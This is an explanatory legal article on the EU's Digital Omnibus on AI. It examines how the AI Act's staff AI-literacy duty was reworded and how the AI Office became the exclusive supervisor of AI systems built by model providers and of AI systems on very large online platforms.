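# The EU Digital Omnibus on AI: the AI literacy duty and AI Office supervision

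## What were the rules before, and what did the Commission propose to change?

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a European Union law that amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It postpones the AI Act's heaviest duties, bans AI tools that make fake nude images of real people without their consent, and reduces paperwork for smaller companies. It also rewrites the rules on what companies must do so that their staff understand the AI they work with, and on whether the Commission or national authorities supervise AI products such as chatbots.

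The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. According to its opening recital (recitals are the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators explain their reasons), the Act is meant to let AI products circulate freely across the EU under one set of rules that protects health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of the Act's rules depend on how risky a system or practice is. It prohibits a short list of practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, as some credit decisions do, or if it is tied to a product that Annex I covers, such as a lift or a medical device. Most other systems carry much lighter duties. The duties start in stages, so legislators could still change some of them before they applied.

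### Providers, deployers, models and systems

The Act assigns duties by role. Suppose a company trains a large language model, software that can translate, summarise, answer questions and write code. It is a general-purpose AI model because it can do many distinct tasks and developers can build it into many products. The company then builds a chatbot around the model, with an interface and some filters, and sells the chatbot under its own name. The chatbot, the application that people use, is an AI system. An accountancy firm buys subscriptions so that its staff can draft letters to clients.

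The company is the provider of both the model and the system. The accountancy firm is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. An accountant who uses the same chatbot at home to plan a holiday is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

If a software house instead licenses the model and builds its own chatbot for accountants, it is the provider of that chatbot, and the company that trained the model is the provider of the model only. This doesn't change the accountancy firm's literacy duty, but it greatly affects who supervises the chatbot.

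### The original literacy duty

Article 4 applied to both providers and deployers, so the AI company and the accountancy firm both had to comply. Under the original wording, preserved in the European Commission's online edition, *Article 4*, they had to take steps "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI systems on their behalf. This includes contractors, according to the law firm CMS in *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to know their opportunities and risks.

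The level of literacy that counted as sufficient depended on the staff's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which the company used the system, and the people it used the system on. A bank whose staff relied on a system to score loan applicants plausibly had more to teach than an accountancy firm whose staff drafted letters with a chatbot, because the bank's mistakes would affect applicants who never chose the tool. The Act did not set a number of training hours, a syllabus or a certificate.

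The AI literacy duty applied from 2 February 2025, well before most of the Act did. The compliance website SAIG points out that it applied regardless of the system's risk class, to an organisation that edits text with ChatGPT as much as to one that makes credit decisions with a high-risk system.

The words "to their best extent" made Article 4 a duty of effort. A company that had made a serious and suitable attempt could argue that it had complied even if some employees remained poorly informed. When the European Commission argued for removing the duty in recital 5 of its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), it left out this qualifier and described Article 4 as an obligation to ensure the AI literacy of staff, which made the old rule sound somewhat stricter than it was.

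### Who supervised what

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that carries out the Commission's tasks under the AI Act. Its powers over models and over systems come from separate provisions, and only its powers over systems were unclear.

Chapter V of the Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 88, as it appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce that chapter, and the Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office. The Office can request documents, evaluate a model, demand measures against risks, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. National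 authorities can ask the Commission to act, but they do not enforce Chapter V themselves.

National market surveillance authorities normally check whether AI systems comply and can order their correction or withdrawal. The original Article 75(1) made an exception where one company makes both the model and the system, as in the first version of the chatbot above. It gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise compliance", including all the powers of a market surveillance authority, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*.

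The word "exclusively" did not appear there. A lawyer could therefore argue that the AI Office's powers came on top of the national ones, especially since the same legislators had written "exclusive" into Article 88 when they meant it. The best counterargument is recital 161 of the Act, which calls for supervision at Union level where model and system have the same provider, "to avoid overlapping competences", and leaves national authorities responsible "in all other cases". The recital seems to describe a single supervisor, but a recital only helps to interpret a provision and cannot by itself take a power away from a national authority. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, said the Act "arguably" gave national authorities shared competence over these systems. That seems right, because although the legislators probably intended a single supervisor, they did not clearly provide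 for one.

A provider selling a chatbot built on its own model throughout the EU could in principle have faced questions about the same product from both the AI Office and several national authorities. National authorities were clearly responsible for the software house's chatbot, because the model and the system had different providers. However, the company that trained the model might hold information those authorities needed. Recital 161 allowed an authority to ask the AI Office for help if it could not finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacked information about the underlying model.

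### Why the Commission wanted an omnibus

An EU omnibus is a package that amends several existing laws together, usually to simplify them. Governments and the Commission had come to believe that the volume of EU regulation was holding back European companies. A 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, did much to spread this view. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release republished by the EU's diplomatic service, counts ten omnibus packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming and chemicals to defence and cars. The digital package of 19 November 2025 contained two proposals, the Digital Omnibus on AI and another on data protection, privacy and cybersecurity. The data proposal has moved more slowly, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on those rules only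 on 21 October 2026.

The European Commission said it proposed the changes mainly because preparations for applying the Act were running late. Many providers of high-risk systems were waiting for harmonised standards, which translate the Act's general requirements into technical specifications that engineers can follow. These standards were behind schedule, and member states were slow to designate their national authorities and the bodies that assess systems before sale. As a result, companies faced higher compliance costs than expected. The Commission had heard this in several consultations during 2025, including a call for evidence that drew 513 responses and a panel in which 106 smaller companies answered in writing.

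These delays are a good argument for postponing the high-risk duties, but a weaker one for the two changes discussed here. Article 4 needed no technical standard and had already applied for nine months. The Commission justified changing it mainly by citing the burden on smaller companies and claiming that one rule could not suit everyone. It argued that central supervision would clarify roles and make enforcement more coherent.

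The Commission estimated that the proposal as a whole could save EUR 297.2 to 433.2 million. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives a slightly lower upper figure of EUR 429.5 million a year. Of this, EUR 222.75 million comes from changing the literacy duty, EUR 68 to 204 million from the new timetable for high-risk systems, and EUR 2.5 million from extending small-business privileges to somewhat larger companies. The literacy change therefore made up between half and three quarters of the estimated savings, depending on which end of the Commission's range one uses. It was the largest single item, although the problem the Commission said the package would address was late standards.

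The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, the study in which it normally compares ways of reaching a goal. It argued that the amendments were "technical in nature", that they only made rules already agreed at political level work more efficiently, and that it had no options to meaningfully compare. Instead, a staff working document set out the expected savings and stakeholders' views. Niestadt notes that not all stakeholders accepted this, and that the Commission's own guidelines require an assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options.

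The argument is hard to accept, at least for the literacy duty. The Commission could have exempted small companies or reworded the duty, but it chose to move the duty to public authorities. Parliament and Council later chose to reword it. According to Niestadt, the smaller companies that answered the Commission's call for evidence had asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

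The Commission's proposal would have removed the literacy duty from companies and instead required the Commission and the member states to encourage companies to train their staff. It would also have given the AI Office exclusive competence over most AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines (those that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month). National authorities could not have acted in parallel in these areas.

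### From proposal to law

A Commission proposal binds nobody. It becomes law only when the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, agree on the same text. Here that took about seven months, and publication took another:

- **19 November 2025:** The Commission published the proposal, COM(2025) 836.
- **13 March 2026:** The Council adopted its negotiating mandate.
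- **26 March 2026:** Parliament adopted its amendments, a date recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).
- **7 May 2026:** Negotiators for Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement.
- **16 June 2026:** Parliament approved the agreed text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).
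- **29 June 2026:** The Council adopted it at a meeting in Luxembourg, as the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) shows.
- **8 July 2026:** Parliament and Council signed the regulation.
- **24 July 2026:** The EU published it in its Official Journal.
- **27 July 2026:** It entered into force, on the third day after publication.

Sources date the May agreement to either 6 or 7 May, and 7 May is better supported. The EEAS release lists the Council's announcement under 6 May, but the same list misdates the Commission's proposal by two days. Agence Europe, which published *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, gives 7 May. So does a Parliament press release from that day, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reprints. In it, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, speaks of a deal reached "this morning". The talks may have run past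 midnight, which would explain both dates.

The amendment was urgent because many of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Unless it was in force by then, companies would have had to comply with rules that the legislators had already agreed to postpone. It came into force six days before that deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The literacy duty and the supervision rule had no such deadline, but they were in the same text and so followed the same timetable.

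The proposal to take the AI literacy duty off companies failed. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though Lewis Silkin, a law firm, reads the new wording as requiring no particular result. The proposal for central supervision was adopted. The European Commission's *Article 75* now describes the AI Office's powers over the systems in question as exclusive, except in areas such as law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions, where national authorities stay in charge.

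## Must companies still make their staff AI-literate?

Companies must still take steps towards AI literacy, but no longer have to aim for a sufficient level of it. The original Article 4, the Commission's draft and the law now in force differ mainly in who must act and in the verb that describes the duty.

| Version | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from 2 February 2025 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, as best they can, a sufficient level of AI literacy |
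| Proposal of November 2025, never in force | The Commission and the member states | "Encourage" providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level |
| Law since 27 July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |

The European Commission's draft kept a sufficient level of AI literacy as a goal, but companies would not have had to pursue it. The Commission and the member states would have met their own duty by offering courses, information and exchanges of good practice, which companies could have ignored.

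The European Parliament and Council put the duty back on companies but replaced "ensure" with "support the development of". The earlier wording required companies to aim at an outcome, even if they only had to do their best. Under the new wording, they must do something useful to develop their staff's AI literacy, whatever level the staff reach. The legislators added that companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

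This probably doesn't make every measure sufficient. A company must still consider what its staff already know, where they use the system and whom it affects. If it sends the same ten-minute video to its programmers and its receptionists, it will struggle to show that it considered any of this. An authority or a court might be more lenient, since the text sets no minimum.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission and the member states to "support and facilitate" companies' efforts, particularly those of small and medium-sized firms. The Commission must also publish practical examples of compliance on its single information platform, the website where it collects guidance on the AI Act.

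Under paragraph 3, the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states coordinate how they apply the Act, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. The recommendations are meant to help the Commission and the member states promote literacy, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from them. The Board must take European competence frameworks into account. Recital 8 names two, one for citizens in general and one for primary and secondary schools, and neither is specifically about training employees. Paragraph 3 sets no deadline for the recommendations, and paragraph 2 sets none for its examples.

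### A firm of 40 people

Suppose ten people at a 40-person firm use a chatbot to draft letters to customers. Under the AI Act, the firm is a deployer. Drafting routine letters is not normally a high-risk use, so Article 4 is the Act's only rule on training these ten people.

Under the original version, the firm had to try to bring the ten, and any freelancer who wrote letters for it, to a level of AI literacy that the owner judged sufficient. The letter writers plausibly needed to know that a chatbot can invent a price or a deadline, that they should not paste in confidential customer data without knowing where it goes, and that someone must read each letter before it is sent. If an authority thought this was too little, the owner could reply that the firm had done its best.

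Under the proposal, the firm would have had no duty. It might have received an invitation to a free online course, but the owner could have ignored it.

Under the law in force, the firm must take AI literacy measures that suit these ten people and this task. An hour going through some bad letters, with a page of written rules for newcomers, would probably be enough. The firm doesn't have to test anyone, and it is not in breach just because one employee learned nothing, but it must do more than hand out the passwords. Article 4 does not require records, but a dated list of who attended is an easy way to prove the session took place.

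A firm that took the original duty seriously can therefore carry on as before. The new wording matters more to firms that were unsure whether they had done enough.

### Why did the Commission want to move the duty?

The Commission objected to the burden on smaller companies. In recital 5 of the proposal, it also argued that a one-size-fits-all rule was ineffective, and that AI literacy should be "a strategic priority, regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions".

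The one-size-fits-all argument is weak, because the original Article 4 required companies to adapt their measures to their staff and circumstances. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, reports that participants at a round table in September 2025 worried instead that the rule was too vague. National authorities would have had wide discretion over what counted as "sufficient", and this deterred businesses and public bodies. That complaint is reasonable, but clearer wording or guidance could have addressed it.

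The same document presents as a finding that the duty "does not achieve its objective". However, its chapter on the AI Act includes evidence about cost but no measurement of what employees knew before or after February 2025.

That evidence comes from a survey of companies in the AI Pact, whose members pledge to follow parts of the Act early. The survey ran from 16 to 30 September 2025 and drew 44 responses, almost half from companies with more than 750 employees. Asked about Article 4, 54.05% said they had already been training staff before it applied but had incurred extra costs because they were unsure what it required. With so few responses, that percentage can only mean 20 out of 37. The extra cost was put at up to EUR 10,000 a year by 36.11%, between EUR 10,000 and 50,000 by 16.67%, and more than EUR 100,000 by 8.33%.

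The Commission reasoned that the average company would pay far less, since training costs grow with the number of staff and the survey contained too many large companies. It settled on "up to EUR 1,000" per company without showing how it reached that number. It then took the 1.65 million EU companies with at least ten employees, assumed that 13.5% of them use AI, and multiplied:

1,650,000 × 0.135 × EUR 1,000 = EUR 222.75 million a year

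This literacy saving made up at least half of the estimated total saving for the whole proposal. By the same method, the literacy saving would reach EUR 1.24 billion a year if the EU met its target of 75% of companies using AI in 2030.

The estimated saving depends almost entirely on the figure of EUR 1,000 per company, and would halve if the true average were EUR 500. The Commission introduced the figure as a maximum but used it as an average in its summary table, and it counted the full EUR 222.75 million even in its lowest estimate of the total savings. However, the calculation also understates the saving by leaving out companies with fewer than ten employees, despite the particular concern for smaller firms in recital 5. For the 40-person firm, EUR 1,000 comes to EUR 25 per employee, or EUR 100 for each person who uses the chatbot.

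The Commission said that companies would train their staff even without a legal duty, so its savings estimate counted only the spending that the duty added. If that extra spending pays for useful training, abolishing the duty saves money but loses some literacy, and the Commission put no value on that loss. If it pays for lawyers to work out what "sufficient" means, good guidance could save much of it without changing the law. The survey question was about costs that arose from uncertainty, which suggests that legal advice and similar expenses were a substantial part. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticised the savings estimates for the digital package as a whole as "overly simplistic and one-sided", a description that fits the literacy estimate well.

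Nobody had properly assessed the AI literacy duty when it became law. Parliament and Council added it as Article 4 while negotiating the original Act, after the Commission had finished its impact assessment. The Commission pointed this out, but then proposed removing the duty without properly assessing that change either.

### Would the rules for high-risk systems have been enough?

The Commission also said that training duties for deployers of high-risk systems would remain. It was referring to Article 26(2), which requires these deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support. A bank that uses a high-risk system to score loan applicants must therefore make sure that the employee who oversees the scores can do so.

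This is much narrower than Article 4. It concerns the people who carry out the oversight, and it does not apply to the firm with the letter-writing chatbot. The Commission's original impact assessment estimated that no more than 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The AI Act would have contained no training duty for users of the rest.

Article 26 also did not apply yet, and the same proposal postponed it along with other high-risk rules. The rules for uses such as credit scoring would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and on 2 December 2027 at the latest. If the proposal had become law unchanged in July 2026, even the bank could have gone about 16 months without any training duty under the AI Act. The Commission described the text of Article 26 accurately in its reassurance but did not mention the delay.

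The final law also postpones Article 26. But the law keeps Article 4, so the bank still has to take measures for its staff in the meantime.

### Who wanted to keep the duty, and who wanted it gone?

Two data protection bodies wanted to keep the duty on companies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted on 20 January, argues that companies should remain responsible because literate staff raise ethical and social awareness of what AI can do well and badly. The two bodies did not object to a new duty on public authorities, provided it was added to the existing one. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) wrote that the new duty should "complement, not replace" the responsibility of the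 organisations that develop and use AI.

EuroCommerce (2026), which represents retailers and wholesalers, supported the Commission. It called the duty "too broad and vague" and said that small firms outside the technology sector could hardly comply with it and were exposed to fraudulent offers. The warning about fraud is a good practical point, since a frightened shop owner who doesn't know what the law requires can easily be sold a worthless certificate. EuroCommerce expected companies to continue their own training voluntarily.

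Consumer and labour organisations were hostile to the proposal, although some of their criticism was about the whole package. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called the literacy change "a concerning reversal" in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, rejected the claim that the amendments were merely technical and accused the Commission of watering down standards that serve the common good. Trade unions, NGOs and individual citizens had already warned against lowering the AI Act's protection when the Commission consulted them in autumn 2025. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, workers and other civil society groups, welcomed simplification but warned against weakening the Act's existing safeguards.

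The member states were divided over the AI literacy duty. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects written remarks from 21 governments, 12 of which addressed literacy. At that stage, the draft still had public authorities encouraging companies to make their staff AI-literate.

Estonia and Slovenia wanted the duty on companies restored, and both proposed text to do so. Estonia considered AI skills necessary for competitiveness and relevant to every job. It accepted that companies differ, but concluded that governments should help them comply, especially the small ones, instead of taking over the responsibility. Slovenia argued that public support could not replace binding obligations. It wanted employees to know the basics of how AI works, where it fails and how it can affect human rights. Belgium asked for shared responsibility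 but did not propose any text.

Germany's position was closer to the Commission's. It said the duty had caused "too many uncertainties among businesses" and asked for practical guidelines, free online courses and a recital on managers' general duty to select and deploy staff properly. Spain had no objection to the draft. Sweden also accepted it, but wanted the text to specify that governments would use existing resources to encourage AI literacy.

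Other governments doubted that encouragement would achieve much by itself. Poland wanted the Commission to provide common guidelines, training materials and money, particularly for small firms and public administrations. Portugal feared that each of the 27 countries would develop its own standard of literacy, and pointed out that the draft was unclear about supervision and enforcement. Austria proposed a firmer and more detailed training duty for providers and deployers of high-risk systems.

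### How did the compromise come about?

The change came late. The Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which the country chairing the Council circulated on 12 February, still kept the Commission's verb, "encourage". It added recommendations from the Board, a reference to competence frameworks and a reminder that the high-risk training rules still applied. These additions made it clearer what public authorities would do, but required nothing new of companies.

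Governments submitted comments by late February, and by the time of the May agreement the duty was back on companies. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026), the member states' permanent representatives confirmed the agreed text on 13 May.

The final Article 4 shares the structure and some of the vocabulary of Estonia's proposal. Estonia had suggested that public authorities support companies, "with a particular focus on SMEs", in developing AI literacy skills, while the companies kept their duty. However, Estonia also wanted companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, and the legislators dropped that. The Board's recommendations come from the Council's February draft, and the practical examples partly provide the guidance that Germany and Poland had requested. The wording alone can't show who persuaded whom, and Parliament had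 a say in all of it.

The legislators also revised the Commission's argument for abolishing the duty. Recital 8 of the final law repeats much of it, including the burden on smaller companies and the line about a strategic priority, but no longer describes the duty as ineffective. Its only objection is to "stringent obligations to ensure a sufficient level", which is a reason to soften the duty rather than abolish it.

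This seems a sensible outcome. The strongest complaint was that companies could not tell what "sufficient" meant, and the new text removes the word but still requires them to act. The drawback is that a company can now comply with fairly modest training, even if its staff use AI for work where mistakes are serious.

### Can an authority punish a firm that does nothing?

A company can probably be fined for breaching Article 4, the AI literacy duty, but this depends on national law. Article 99 of the AI Act requires member states to set penalties for breaches of the Act, and it caps the fines for a list of specific duties that does not include Article 4. This could mean either that member states are free to choose a suitable penalty for breaches of Article 4 or that they may not impose a fine for them.

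France raised this problem in its comments to the Council. It warned that people might read the list as complete, so that breaches of any duty outside it would carry no financial penalty. France evidently thought governments should be able to fine such breaches, and it proposed stating in a recital that national penalties "can be administrative fines".

Recital 8 gives France's view some support, since its mention of "potential sanctions" in connection with literacy would make little sense if none were possible. But a recital cannot create a fine, so an authority needs a basis in national law to impose one. Many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for notifying the Commission of their authorities and penalty rules. The 40-person firm could therefore face a fine in one country and only a warning or an order to train its staff in another.

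The new wording also makes violations harder to prove. Under the original version, an authority could argue that a company's training was not a serious attempt to reach a sufficient level. Now it has to show that the company took no measures, or none that suited its staff and the way they use AI. An authority can establish that a company gave no training by asking for evidence of it, but a case against a company that ran a short, mediocre course would be hard to win. The AI Office's power to impose fines may also extend to Article 4 for providers whose systems it supervises.

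## Which AI systems does the AI Office now supervise?

The AI Office supervises two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose AI model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in the same undertaking (in EU law, an economic unit that can include several companies). This group has four exceptions. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise everything else, including nearly every organisation that only uses AI.

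The Commission's draft already contained both groups. The first covered every system that came from the same provider as its model, except systems related to Annex I products. The second depended only on where the system ran, regardless of who developed it. Inside Privacy summarised the first group as the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but that group also included ordinary chatbots.

### How the first group changed

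The European Parliament and the Council widened the first group to include companies that belong to the same undertaking. In the Council's February 2026 collection of comments, Poland had warned that a company could otherwise avoid the AI Office's supervision by placing its model and its product in two separate but fully dependent legal entities.

Czechia and Italy objected that "undertaking" was undefined. Czechia pointed out that the AI Act's article on fines uses the same word for a single offender, and Italy suggested "group" instead. The final law keeps "undertaking" without defining it. In EU competition law, a parent company and a subsidiary it controls normally count as one undertaking, and that meaning would fit here. It is less clear whether a software company and a model maker would count as one undertaking if the software company holds a large minority stake in the model maker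 and builds products on its model.

The legislators also narrowed the group. National authorities keep the following systems even if one company made both the model and the system:

- systems related to Annex I products, as in the proposal;
- critical infrastructure systems under point 2 of Annex III, such as safety components in road traffic or the electricity supply;
- systems that law enforcement bodies, border authorities or financial institutions provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)";
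- systems for the administration of justice under point 8 of Annex III, such as tools that help judges research the law.

Because of a drafting problem, the exception for police, border guards and financial institutions does nothing for the police if read literally. It is limited to systems under Article 74(6), which covers only high-risk systems that regulated financial institutions market or use in direct connection with their financial services. Article 74(8), which Austria cited when it asked for an exception, covers national supervision of police and border systems. A court would probably apply the limit only to financial institutions, since the legislators must have mentioned the police for some reason.

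This exception depends on who provides the system. If a model maker uses its own model to build a tool for analysing evidence and sells the tool to the police, the AI Office supervises the model maker, and a national authority supervises the police as deployer. The justice exception depends on the system's purpose, so it also covers a private company's research tool for judges. The justice exception does not cover systems intended to influence elections, although point 8 includes them.

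The Netherlands had wanted to exclude more systems from the AI Office's supervision, including those that assess people's entitlement to public benefits, but the legislators did not agree. If a welfare agency trained its own general-purpose model and used it to check claims, the AI Office would therefore supervise the agency as both provider and deployer.

National authorities still supervise most deployers. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. This rule applies to both groups, but the four exceptions apply only to the first. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system runs inside a designated online marketplace and decides which shoppers may pay in instalments. Article 74(6) assigns supervision to the national financial supervisor, but the clause on platforms gives the AI Office exclusive competence and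 has no exception for banks. The AI Office would probably supervise the system, although the legislators may not have considered such a case.

### Seven cases

The table shows how the final text applies to some typical cases, assuming that the chatbot, the hiring tools and the sister company's product run outside any designated platform.

| Case | Supervisor | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|
| A model maker's own chatbot | AI Office | Article 75(1)(a): same provider |
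| The model maker's hiring tool, built on its own model | AI Office | Article 75(1)(a): same provider, and no exception for hiring |
| A start-up's hiring tool, built on a rented model | National authority | Outside Article 75(1)(a): different providers in different undertakings |
| A sister company's writing assistant, built on the model maker's model | AI Office | Article 75(1)(a): same undertaking |
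| A bank's credit scorer, built on the bank's own general-purpose model | National authority, normally the financial supervisor | Article 75(1)(a)(iii), together with Article 74(6) |
| An outside company's assistant inside a designated platform | AI Office | Article 75(1)(b): integrated into the platform |
| A hospital that merely uses the model maker's chatbot | National authority, for the hospital's own duties | Last subparagraph of Article 75(1): deployer outside the provider's undertaking |

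Austria would have disputed the result for the model maker's hiring tool. It argued that a general-purpose AI system serves many purposes while a high-risk system has a specific one, so the old Article 75 could never have put a high-risk system under the AI Office's supervision. But Article 75(1) refers to systems *based on* general-purpose models, and a tool with a single purpose can run on such a model. The new paragraph 1a removes any doubt, because it requires providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's competence to report serious incidents to the Office.

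The same high-risk duties will apply to both hiring tools from 2 December 2027. Until then, their different supervisors have little to enforce against either company.

The bank's case assumes the bank has its own general-purpose model. Most credit scorers use much narrower statistical models, so they were never in the first group. If the bank instead bought a scorer that a model maker had built on the maker's own model, the exception would not apply, because the provider would no longer be a financial institution. The AI Office would supervise the model maker, and the financial supervisor would supervise the bank's use of the tool.

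The AI Office supervises the outside company that provides the assistant inside the platform. If the platform is only a deployer and belongs to a different undertaking, a national authority supervises the platform's own duties under the AI Act, even though the AI Office is involved only because of the platform.

The split is easier to defend for the hospital. A national authority checks whether the hospital has taken measures to support its staff's AI literacy, and the AI Office checks whether the chatbot complies. If a patient complains that a doctor relied on a wrong answer, both may have to investigate.

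### How does this fit with the Digital Services Act?

The second group is the AI systems of the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission already supervises these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries. In recital 32, the European Parliament and Council explain that the Commission should be able to apply that law and the AI Act to them coherently. A service's AI systems join this group only once the Commission has formally designated the service, even if it already has enough users to qualify.

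The Digital Services Act requires these services to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, such as the spread of illegal content, and to undergo independent audits. Recital 32 makes these duties the "first point of entry" for assessing an AI system inside the service. If a social network adds an AI assistant, the Commission would start with the network's own risk assessment, and its Digital Services Act staff may ask the AI Office for an opinion.

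The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. It needs this power because the two laws require different things. For example, a social network might assess the assistant's risks carefully, while the assistant's provider fails to meet the AI Act's requirement to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine.

Authorities may use information from proceedings under one law in proceedings under the other only if the company agrees. This is odd because the Commission is responsible for both. Under Article 3(47), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), references to the AI Office mean the Commission. One team of officials could therefore hold a document that another team may not use unless the company consents or the second team obtains it using its own powers. The rule protects companies, which might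 otherwise be less open in their risk assessments, but it weakens the argument that a single supervisor will have all the relevant information.

When setting a fine, the authorities should take into account any final fine that the same provider has already received for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate to the infringement. The recital gives no formula for this. A provider could still receive two fines if it broke each law in a different way.

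### Who should supervise?

The main argument for central supervision is that the Commission already has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. A chatbot's behaviour depends heavily on its model, so an authority that can examine both is better placed to find the cause of a problem. Central supervision also means that a company selling the same chatbot in 27 countries avoids 27 possible interpretations of a rule. Germany was sceptical about much of the change but supported central supervision for large platforms and recognised that it could relieve national authorities of some work.

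But the AI Office's exclusive authority covers only the AI Act. EU data protection law still applies, so a national data protection authority can investigate how the chatbot handles personal data. The EDPB and EDPS therefore asked the AI Office to coordinate closely with these authorities where privacy is at risk. The final Article 75 requires the Office to consult authorities involved in applying the AI Act "where appropriate", which is a fairly weak duty.

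Estonia objected to the Council's draft on grounds of subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. It called the draft "legally questionable" because the AI Office would have exclusive competence regardless of a system's risk or cross-border effects, and proposed limiting the Office to cases with cross-border aspects. That limit would have changed little for a chatbot sold throughout the EU, and companies and authorities could have argued at length about which cases qualified. Estonia's objection is stronger in the case of the welfare agency, whose system may never affect anyone outside one country.

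Ireland objected to the rule on platforms because it wanted to see whether the division of work under the Digital Services Act had succeeded before the EU gave the Commission more power. It proposed that the AI Office act only if the authority in the company's home country had not. Many large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Irish authorities had more power to lose than most. That doesn't make the objection wrong, but Ireland's proposal would have left much of the supervision of these platforms to a single national authority, and people in the other 26 EU countries would have depended on how well that authority did its job.

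The argument that sector experts should supervise AI in their field succeeded for finance. Germany wanted financial supervisors to keep responsibility for credit and insurance systems, and ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, asked for "sector-led supervision for financial services" with strong coordination between the authorities. Ireland asked whether the AI Office or a national authority would supervise a credit-scoring system built on its developer's own model. Under the exception for financial institutions, a national authority supervises such a system if a bank provides it and built the model.

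The European Central Bank's (2026) opinion, adopted on 13 March and published on 15 April, shows that expertise in banking does not guarantee readiness to enforce the AI Act, though it does not discuss the AI Office's competence. The ECB explained that banking supervisors generally "will not or cannot" pursue breaches of the Act, because their task is to keep banks sound. A banking supervisor and a market surveillance authority could even give a bank conflicting guidance on closely linked models. The ECB asked for a clear legal basis for the two kinds of authority to exchange information, but acknowledged that this would not fully solve the problem. Keeping supervision national therefore doesn't by itself put one well-informed authority in charge.

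Austria argued that only independent national authorities should examine AI systems used in areas such as policing, asylum and the courts, because a supervisor gains deep insight into internal processes and data. It also wanted national authorities to keep enforcing the Act's prohibitions, because those prohibitions protect fundamental rights. Poland feared that the Commission could gain access to sensitive data about millions of people through public bodies' systems.

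The legislators addressed some of these concerns. Public bodies that only use AI stay under national supervision, and a national authority must assist the AI Office whenever an investigation involves access to a public authority's data or system. But the legislators made no exception for the Act's prohibitions. A rejected job applicant may also have to work out whether the fault lies with the employer, which a national authority supervises, or with the tool's provider, which the AI Office may supervise.

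Another worry was that the AI Office might not act. The Netherlands warned that national authorities might suspect a breach but be unable to intervene. According to DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026), the EDPB and EDPS supported central supervision but also worried that a duty to cooperate might not help national authorities if the Office was slow or unwilling to act.

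The final law lets a national authority send the AI Office a reasoned request. Within four months, the Office must either say that it intends to use its powers or explain why it will not. This makes inaction visible, but the national authority still cannot take over the case, and four months is a long wait if a system is already harming people.

### Does the boundary treat similar products differently?

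If a model maker and a start-up sell equally risky hiring tools to the same employers, the AI Office supervises the model maker and a national authority supervises the start-up. If the model maker then buys the start-up, the start-up's tool moves to the AI Office, even if its code is unchanged. Germany complained that responsibility would "arbitrarily change" depending on who developed the model, when it should depend on the system's risk.

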